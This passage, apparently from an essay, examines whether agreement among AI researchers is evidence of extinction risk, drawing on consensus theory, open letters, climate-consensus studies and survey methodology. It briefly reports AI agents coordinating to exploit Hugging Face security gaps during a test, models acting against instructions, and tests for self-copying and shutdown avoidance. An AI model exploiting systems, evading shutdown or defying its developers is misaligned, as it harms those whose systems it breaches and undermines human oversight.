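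Solomon concludes that dissent is often healthy in a science. If rival theories each have some success in predicting or explaining events, researchers should divide between them in proportion to that success, and should all agree only when one theory has all the success. By this standard, the disagreement among AI researchers is reasonable, and complete agreement at this stage would be more suspicious. People who fear AI can point to systems that have caused harm nobody asked for, and skeptics can point to failed predictions of rapid disruption.

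A consensus can have a few dissenters. Miller imagines 100 people who each have a 95% chance of believing a claim. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 believe it is below 1%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. He therefore requires very wide agreement rather than unanimity, and sets three conditions that a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

One condition for treating agreement as evidence is that the people who agree mean the same thing and apply the same standards of evidence, which Miller calls social calibration. His counterexample is the document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. On one scholar's account, communities with very different views could act as if they agreed because terms such as "reproductive rights" stayed open to interpretation. Talk of catastrophic AI risk has the same weakness, because p(doom)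 figures do not all refer to the same outcome or period. People also apply different standards of evidence. Khlaaf wants falsifiable claims, while Hubinger was willing to publish a personal probability.

Miller also requires that different kinds of evidence appear to support the same conclusion, and that no one suppress evidence against it. He asks only for apparent support because scientists have no single accepted way to combine different kinds of evidence, and reasonable people can weigh them differently. For AI risk, the evidence includes theoretical arguments, laboratory tests and real incidents. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* describes one incident from July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents coordinated to exploit security gaps at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while pursuing a goal they had in a test. Such incidents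 and the theoretical arguments both support the claim that AI systems can cause harm their developers did not intend. Neither measures the chance of extinction, and inferring a risk of extinction from that claim still depends mostly on argument.

Finally, the people who agree should be socially diverse. In Miller's thought experiment, every available study finds that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and the studies use different methods, but tobacco companies funded all of them, directly or indirectly. The funding explains the agreement better than knowledge does, despite the variety of methods. Miller wants variety in other respects too, because it guards against influences that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a drug trial.

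Worried AI researchers have fairly diverse sources of funding. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are as concerned as experts with ties, and cites a survey of conference authors who were mostly academics. He adds that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. If he is right, commercial interest cannot be the main reason for the concern. But academics and company staff often have the same training and read the same arguments, so independence from an employer is only one kind of independence that matters.

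### Joint statements that hide disagreement

Experts sometimes present themselves as agreeing when they know they don't. The standard case comes from John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), a study of geneticists who had to decide how much radiation people could safely receive. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published their conclusions in *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, which concealed the geneticists' large disagreements about safe doses. According to Miller's summary, the geneticists feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if they saw geneticists quarrelling, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

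Beatty describes the published position as "jointly accepted". Members of a group can jointly accept a claim, agreeing to let it stand as the group's position and defend it in public, without each believing it. Their statement is good evidence of what the group decided to say but weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the group might have issued it even if the claim were false.

Hiding disagreement also harms the people who have to act on the advice. *On Masks and Masking*, which applies Beatty's idea to COVID-19, argues that experts overemphasised the risks to children because they worried that people would otherwise stop following recommendations, and that this contributed to school closures. Officials could have used the missing information to judge which risks were reasonable to take.

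Public statements on AI risk could hide disagreement whether they are alarming or reassuring. The organisers of a joint warning have reason to choose wording that people with different views can accept. If Coxon is right that many senior researchers are more alarmed in private than in the press, reassuring public statements from lab staff also hide disagreement, and even a large number of them would be poor evidence that the field is calm. In a useful joint document, the authors would state where they differ and by how much.

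### How many opinions a long list contains

Goldman's point about the guru also applies to numerical estimates. Suppose *n* researchers each make an estimate, and each estimate is the truth plus some error. If the errors are unrelated, those that are too high tend to cancel out those that are too low, and the average becomes more reliable as *n* grows. If the researchers share sources or habits of thought, many of them will be wrong in the same direction, and averaging won't remove the error they share.

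Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the opinions vary independently and 1 when they all err together. If every opinion is equally reliable on its own, and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of them, the effective number of opinions is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. If a single opinion has variance *v*, the average of *m* independent opinions has variance *v*/*m*, and the average of *n* correlated ones has variance (*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent opinions that would be as reliable as the correlated group.

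One open letter about AI had 1,134 signatories. The table gives the formula's results for a group of that size and for one of 350, roughly the number who signed the 2023 statement on its first day.

| Average correlation | 350 people | 1,134 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 1,134 |
| 0.01 | 78 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between people's opinions, which would be hard to notice in any one pair, makes 1,134 opinions equivalent to about 92 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 10, and increasing the group from 350 people to 1,134 adds less than a fifth of one independent opinion. For a correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent opinions cannot exceed 1/*r*, however large the group is.

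These correlations are only illustrations. Nobody knows the right value for AI researchers' views on extinction, or can calculate it by comparing their forecasts with outcomes, because there are no outcomes yet. The formula also treats a signature as an estimate. It assumes that people weren't selected for their opinions, but letters attract people who already agree, and no value of *r* corrects for that.

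A group with a low effective number of independent opinions can still be right. Miller's objection to Goldman applies here too, since discussion can make people's errors smaller as well as more alike. Ten careful opinions may therefore be worth more than a thousand careless ones. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes too far when it dismisses a count of experts because they share the biases everyone has. Climate scientists have those biases too, and their agreement is still evidence. How much a count is worth depends on how strongly the biases affect the answer and whether other evidence can expose them.

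### Why the climate comparison is limited

Climate science is the usual example of expert consensus, partly because researchers have measured agreement in its published literature. For *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes examined the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003. She found that 75% explicitly or implicitly accepted that human activity was changing the climate, and none rejected that view. The other 25% dealt with methods or the ancient climate and took no position on the cause of current climate change.

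John Cook and colleagues (2013) did the same on a larger scale in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 on whether each endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming.

| Position taken in the abstract | Number | Share of all abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed human-caused warming | 3,896 | 32.6% |
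| Took no position | 7,930 | 66.4% |
| Rejected it | 78 | 0.7% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 40 | 0.3% |

The famous 97% figure leaves out abstracts that took no position. Of the 4,014 that took one, 3,896, or 97.1%, endorsed human-caused warming. The figure is therefore a share of papers with a stated view, and people who turn it into "97% of scientists" change what Cook and colleagues counted. Leaving out the other abstracts is reasonable because authors in a settled field rarely restate what everyone accepts. Cook and colleagues also asked authors to rate their own full papers. About 36% of these took no position, a much smaller share than among the abstracts, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed the consensus.

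Counting papers works here because the proposition concerns the cause of something already happening. Temperature records, satellite measurements and basic physics all provide evidence about that cause, and the evidence comes from separate teams in many countries. The count of papers is therefore a rough count of research whose findings could have come out differently.

A similar count for extinction from AI would be hard to interpret. Researchers writing papers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, usually have no reason to mention extinction, and those who don't mention it may reject the idea, accept it or never have considered it. A search for "existential risk" would mostly find authors who thought the subject worth a paper. Nobody can observe a rate of AI extinctions, so authors who did take a position would often repeat or develop the same few arguments,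 and counting their papers would measure how popular those arguments are.

These limits apply within climate science as well. The 97% figure doesn't cover the chance that warming will destroy civilisation, which would also be unprecedented, or what governments should do. The closest equivalent in AI would be a claim such as "current models sometimes act against their developers' instructions", and a review of published experiments might well show strong agreement on that. The small number of studies on existential risk from AI is no reassurance either. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, acknowledges that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act.

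### Should the public defer to AI researchers?

The public often has to decide what to believe without a measured consensus. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, a response to the publicity around Coxon and Hubinger, the writer complains of a prevailing assumption that the people who make the technology must know best. The assumption amounts to this argument:

1. AI researchers are the experts on AI.
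2. They say that the risk is serious.
3. People who are not experts should defer to those who are.
4. So the public should accept that the risk is serious.

Many AI researchers say the risk is serious. But "researchers say" suggests most of the field, and "serious" can mean a 1% chance or a 90% one. Surveys find widespread concern, but estimates of the risk vary greatly. The safest claim is only that many researchers think the risk deserves attention.

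The duty to defer also has limits. *What do experts know* distinguishes expert knowledge from expert opinion and considers what a layperson can learn from expert disagreement about which of the two she is hearing. If specialists disagree sharply, that duty doesn't determine which ones she should follow. She can still treat each of them as an adviser and weigh their reasons, rather than as an authority whose conclusion replaces her own.

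Calling AI researchers "the experts on AI" is misleading because the phrase can mean two things. They are experts on how to design, train and test AI systems. Treating their agreement as evidence about risk assumes they are also experts on how those systems will affect the world, which also depends on how companies, governments and criminals behave. A physicist who designed an atomic bomb could calculate the size of the explosion, but this gave him no special ability to predict whether a president would order its use.

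Hinton's best-known failed forecast shows that someone can be an authority on a technology and still misjudge its effects for reasons outside his field. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. *Fool's Expertise* (2026), a blog post from The Observation Deck, overstates this as a prediction that radiology would no longer exist by 2021, but it is more accurate about why he was wrong. Hinton's own field covered how well software would read medical images, but whether hospitals would still need radiologists depended on what radiologists do all day, which is much more than interpret images. Critics chose this forecast because it failed, so it can't show how often AI researchers are wrong about society.

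Professional forecasters have not clearly shown that they can predict long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that brought together specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Neither group had a record of forecasting events many decades away. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters. It is not known whether skill at short-term prediction carries over to forecasts for the end of the century.

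Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued in a July 2024 essay that nobody has special knowledge of how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of physics. AI extinction has no past cases or tested theory to draw on, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement that we cannot check. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI researchers' estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to join the field. They think a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that an expert's hunch is not an adequate justification, even when it is expressed as a percentage.

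*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published by AI as Normal Technology in September 2026 after Coxon's resignation, criticises commentators for assuming that the warnings were either true or an insincere ploy, when they could also be sincere and wrong. This weakens the argument from expertise, because evidence that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say does not show that they know the warnings to be true. Prospect quotes a related complaint from the linguist Emily Bender about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In the magazine's account, interviewers treat people from the industry with awe and label critics "sceptics".

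Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about precise probabilities, but they do not show that technical knowledge is irrelevant, because it bears on some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Someone would have to build a sufficiently capable system. The system would have to pursue harmful ends, or serve people who do, and its developers would have to fail to notice or stop it. Other institutions would then have to fail to contain the damage. AI researchers know more than most people about capability and control, while specialists in security, government or public health may know more about containing the damage.

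Even skeptics of AI risk treat some technical findings as important. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which skeptics and people concerned about the risk were asked what would change their minds. One of the most important questions for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments mostly didn't move the skeptics, but they said real demonstrations would change their views. People who can run and interpret such tests therefore have knowledge that bears on the risk, even if they can't turn it into a probability of extinction.

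Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar appeal to expertise on one part of the problem, cybersecurity. They call Amodei's claim that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet somewhat hyperbolic but "not obviously outside the realm of possibility". They want it studied, and say that cybersecurity specialists have the right skills to do so. Most of these specialists do not build AI models.

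Much of the dispute over who counts as an expert depends on which part of the problem people think is decisive. If a sufficiently advanced system could defeat any human response, the technical questions settle nearly everything and AI researchers' views deserve most of the weight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread more like other technologies. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of a separate, superintelligent species. On that view, institutions matter more, and so do the people who study them. Each side's choice of experts therefore already assumes part of its answer, so an outsider cannot settle the dispute just by looking for the best-qualified people.

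Disagreement about the experts is still no reason to ignore the risk. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that people who confidently dismiss the risk must hold one of two views. Either they are sure that the chance is negligible, which is hard to justify for a technology nobody has built yet, or they think we should ignore a chance that is not negligible, which is hard to justify when so much is at stake. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on the 2024 essay. If the forecasts are so unreliable, he asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk? This is a fair objection to their confidence about policy, but it doesn't make the forecasts more reliable.

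Governments can also neglect dangers for which there is good evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 report, written before COVID-19 by a panel that the World Health Organization and the World Bank convened, which warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The panel estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations, but governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers probably invest far too little in protection against AI risks as well, for reasons that do not depend on superintelligence.

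High stakes alone do not justify attention to a danger; there must also be some reason to think it is real enough to investigate. Otherwise governments would have to prepare for alien invasions, an example from the 2024 essay. For AI, the reason is that many well-informed people have warned of the danger and can describe a mechanism and point to early signs of it, even though other experts disagree. The warnings do not show whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%, so a policy that makes sense only at the higher figure needs further evidence.

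## What surveys of AI researchers have found

Public warnings show that some researchers are worried, but not what share of the field they make up. Nobody knows how many people declined to sign the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement or never saw it. Survey organisers can invite people without knowing their opinions, and count those who see little danger as well as those who see a lot. Respondents can also answer anonymously, which matters if Coxon is right about what senior researchers think in private.

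Who takes part in a survey can greatly change its results. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar, using a question adapted from a survey of AI researchers. The audience's median answer before the event was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, but also to small changes in the question and the two years between the surveys.

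Like surveys, interviews depend on who agrees to take part. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, describes a series of interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of the three, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, so an average of their answers shouldn't be presented as the view of lab staff.

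### Asking for a probability

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has four times surveyed researchers who published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks them about extinction and about when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

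| Year of survey | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or similar | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure comes from a slightly different question, which AI Impacts has kept in later surveys. Respondents divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey's median answers as 20% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst.

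For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and offered to pay them to take part. About 15% responded. Each person received one of three questions at random about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents gave a probability for in 2023 | Median | Mean |
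|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. The median is only the middle answer, but headlines in January 2024 reported it as the belief of the whole group. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes those headlines as variations on "researchers think there's a 5 percent chance".

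In the second row, respondents who were asked about a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about a catastrophe from AI advances of any kind. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably made the difference, perhaps because a named cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Many respondents evidently had no settled probability in mind before they read the question.

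Forecasts of dates depend on wording even more. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

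Answers about extinction vary less with the wording of the question. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 the median was at least 5% on all four questions, including the one with five outcomes, and that between a third and a half of respondents gave at least 10%. Few were confident of either a good or a bad outcome. About two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

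AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the same page lists its 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Portfolio, gives a detailed account of the results.

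On the general extinction question, the median answer rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median can exaggerate a small change in opinion because most people answer in round numbers, so it tends to jump from one round number to the next. Across the three wordings, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more in 2024. If a few more had answered 5%, the median would have been below 10%, with almost no change in the group's views.

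The range of answers is more informative than the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". He is right that respondents don't agree on a probability. But at least three quarters gave 1% or more, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety, so they agree fairly broadly that the risk deserves attention.

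Survey respondents agreed much less about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of the 2024 respondents chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one. Reporting that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe therefore doesn't justify saying that half of them want to slow down.

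### Asking for one worry

A team at University College London (UCL) chose to ask an open question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from a survey that ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, a preprint website, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. This group is broader than the one AI Impacts invites, and includes scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it.

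The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
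| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The table leaves out most of the categories. Existential risk came sixteenth in the full list, and the team presents the result as a correction to a public debate dominated by extreme threats. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, draws the same conclusion in the post *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

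That judgement affects the ranking. An answer about AI systems escaping human control went under "alignment and control", and one about humans losing their agency went under "disempowerment". A respondent to AI Impacts could have had either in mind when giving a probability. The last five rows of the table add up to 12%, which would put worries about advanced AI ahead of malicious use. The true combined share is probably lower, because one answer can count in several categories and some of these answers may have nothing to do with catastrophe. But O'Donovan and colleagues combined four categories about how people use AI, and reported that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one. They could have done the same for the categories closest to existential risk.

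Even the most common worry on this measure appeared in only about a tenth of the answers. The team's claim that researchers see AI as "normal technology" goes beyond the data. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The team didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had different things in mind, but researchers who think AGI is inevitable don't obviously see AI as a normal technology.

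Among respondents who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of other respondents. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Across all respondents, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

### How both results can be true

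Newspapers could report from these surveys either that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% or 10% chance of extinction or something like it, or that only 3% of AI researchers consider it their biggest worry. The same people could have given both sets of answers, even though the two reports sound contradictory.

A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI ends in catastrophe, but is nearly certain that it will spread false information, may well answer "fake news" when asked for her greatest worry. If 97 of every 100 researchers reasoned like her, a survey would find a median risk estimate of 5%, but only 3% of respondents would name existential risk as their greatest worry. Similarly, 7.1% of the UCL respondents named jobs, but this does not mean that the other 93% expect AI to leave jobs unaffected.

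AI Impacts found the same order of concerns when it asked about particular dangers. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents could choose as many concerns as they liked, so almost half could treat misaligned AI as a serious concern although few would have put it first.

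Still, a 10% chance that everyone dies would be an enormous danger, and we might expect someone who fully believed in it to name it before fake news. The danger may seem distant to her, while false information is already here. Or she may not have been thinking of death. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers critics of the survey's methods and acknowledges that respondents may put little of their probability on literal extinction and more on severe disempowerment or other terrible outcomes.

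A respondent who answers 10% may also be unsure of that figure. The *FAQ* describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than under the usual wording. AI Impacts replies that, as far as Grace knows, nobody has repeated this result, and that a person who means one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good reply to the suggestion that respondents merely struggle to write small numbers, but it is less convincing as evidence that they have a firm probability to report, because answers in 2023 had already varied with the wording of the question.

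Both surveys suggest that AI researchers consider human extinction a real possibility but not their main worry.

### Company and university researchers

Karanam reports that in the UCL survey, researchers at companies in general were about as likely to name existential risk as those at universities. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. These results give little support to the claim, common among journalists, that the people who build AI are more alarmed than everyone else. Company researchers named hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%) more often than university researchers did. Almost none named AI's effects on the environment, compared with 2% at universities and research organisations.

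Industry researchers did not always side with their employers' commercial interests. 43% of them said AI companies should need creators' explicit permission before training on their text or images, compared with 47% of academic researchers, a difference too small to be reliable. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, industry and academic respondents both gave median estimates of at least 5% for the chance of human extinction from AI.

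For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They were concerned that AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement. Academics were more skeptical than lab researchers that this would lead to explosive growth.

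The surveys can't confirm or refute this difference, because "industry" covers any company that employs an AI researcher, and most of these companies are nothing like OpenAI. AI Impacts says that frontier lab staff are probably underrepresented in its 2024 sample, since their employers publish less and less at the conferences it draws the sample from. The 25 interviews cover the labs, but they are too few to give percentages for lab staff. Lab researchers may also disagree with academics about how fast AI will improve but agree with them about how dangerous it is.

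### The people who did not answer

Most of the researchers invited to take the two surveys did not respond. The results therefore represent the whole field only if those researchers would have given similar answers to those who did.

Let *r* be the share of invited people who responded, *p* the share of respondents who gave a certain answer, and *q* the share of non-respondents who would have given it. The true share among everyone invited is

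*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*

The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6% and found that 3.4% named existential risk. If none of the non-respondents would have named it, the true share among everyone invited is 0.076 × 0.034, or about 0.3%. If all of them would have, the true share is about 93%. The survey can't narrow this range without some assumption about the people who didn't answer. The range is slightly wider if we count only the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 3.7% of those invited.

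AI Impacts does no better on this test. In 2024 it reported 1,489 answers to its extinction questions from 19,874 invitations, and 51% of those answers gave a probability of 10% or higher. If everyone invited had answered, the share giving at least 10% could have been anywhere from about 4% to 96%. The median could have been any value, because more than half of those invited did not answer.

Non-respondents are unlikely to all think alike, so a more useful question is how strongly opinion would have to affect willingness to respond to distort the result. Suppose a share *p* of respondents gave a certain answer, and researchers who would give that answer are *k* times as likely to respond as other researchers. The true share among all researchers surveyed is then *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)), which the table gives for several values of *k*.

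| How likely researchers with this view are to respond, compared with others | Existential risk is their greatest worry | They give at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as likely | 0.9% | 21% |
| Twice as likely | 1.7% | 34% |
| Equally likely (as observed) | 3.4% | 51% |
| Half as likely | 6.6% | 68% |
| A quarter as likely | 12% | 81% |

UCL's finding that few researchers put existential risk first holds in every row of the table, but AI Impacts' median of 10% does not. If researchers who gave at least 10% were even 5% more likely to respond than the rest, the true median would be below 10%. The broader finding that a substantial minority see at least a 10% chance is more robust, since a fifth of researchers would still do so even in the top row.

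Critics suspect that the top rows are more accurate. When Grace (2024) posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on a forum, a reader called lilly argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks and so may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts has since replied in detail, with evidence from 2023.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many committed safety researchers the sample could contain. Respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little also gave a median of 5%.

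The last point is the strongest, because it shows that people already worried about AI did not produce the 2023 median. It doesn't show that non-respondents would have agreed. A researcher who thinks speculation about the future of AI is a waste of time might have given a low probability of extinction, but she could have deleted the invitation without knowing that the survey covered it. When AI Impacts asked people who declined in 2024 why they had done so, only 12 of the many thousands replied. Two said they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as distracting from more immediate problems.

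Women were also only about two thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with a first degree from Asia were somewhat less likely to respond but gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate probably reduced the overall figure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve may be overrepresented in surveys of its researchers, though such optimism could go with either more or less fear of extinction.

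AI Impacts has tried to measure how representative its survey respondents are. The UCL team acknowledges that people interested in its questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative, but reports no similar checks.

### The dispute over method

The two groups have criticised each other in print. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future. They also note its focus on existential risk, and argue that asking for a probability hides the diversity and uncertainty in the field and gives people no room to describe risk in their own way.

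This criticism is partly right. Skill at building AI does not prove skill at predicting its effects, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows. AI Impacts largely accepts this and says the forecasts should be treated as rough estimates. It defends collecting them because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey shows otherwise. It also argues that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding.

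The first defence succeeds, because researchers can report that they are worried without being able to predict the future. The second depends on how much technical knowledge helps with this particular guess, which the survey can't test. The complaint about hiding diversity applies better to the headlines than to the survey, whose results show answers from close to zero up to 100% as well as the median. AI Impacts also asks about ordinary dangers such as misinformation and inequality, though respondents mostly just rate the scenarios it gives them, while the UCL team let people name a worry of their own.

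AI Impacts criticizes the UCL survey's response rate, which it puts at 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey. It also says that the researchers chose whom to survey in a way outsiders can't check, reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and excluded 20% of completed surveys.

The 4% and 7.6% response rates given for the UCL survey come from the same data. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 completed it (5.3%), and 4,260 were in the final analysis (4.3%). The 15% response rate for AI Impacts counts everyone who entered any answer, and 14% reached the last question. A fair comparison would therefore be 7.6% against 15% for people who started, or 5.3% against 14% for people who finished. AI Impacts still has a much higher response rate, but the gap is smaller than it claims. The gap narrowed further in 2024, when only 10% responded.

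AI Impacts' complaint about the UCL team's exclusions is also weaker now. In 2024 AI Impacts dropped 472 of its own 2,052 responses (23%), though for a clear reason, since it had invited those people by mistake. The UCL team says it kept completed surveys from people who had given consent, which doesn't fully explain why about a thousand completed surveys are missing. AI Impacts' criticism of whom the team surveyed was a response to an earlier report from 2025. The March 2026 paper states which categories of papers the team searched, for which dates, and how many authors it found.

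Critics have also suggested that AI Impacts may want results that please its funders. Grace replies that the work has been easy to fund and that much of the money goes to respondents, to attract people who would otherwise not take part. That makes deliberate bias less plausible, but the organisation's interests can still influence which questions it asks. The same is true of the UCL team, which argues in its paper that the field of AI safety has prioritised speculative risks over immediate ones. Each team chose questions that suited its interests and produced figures it could use.

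### Other surveys

Some surveys have asked about topics other than the probability of extinction or a single worry. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In that survey, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 77% gave priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. Neither result shows how dangerous the respondents think AGI would be, since a researcher can doubt that current methods will produce AGI and still fear AGI produced by other methods.

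The Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public. According to Portfolio, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 17% of the public. Both groups wanted more regulation. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that the largest group, about 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. This fits AI Impacts' finding that optimists often assign some probability to disaster, so dividing researchers into "AI optimists" and "AI pessimists" is misleading.

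Severin Field, one of the three researchers who carried out the 25 interviews, had earlier surveyed 111 AI experts about how well they knew the main ideas of AI safety. The least concerned tended to be the least familiar with those ideas. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so this may not mean that understanding the arguments makes people worried. AI Impacts found a much weaker pattern in its far larger sample, where respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who had thought little about them.

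### What may have changed since 2024

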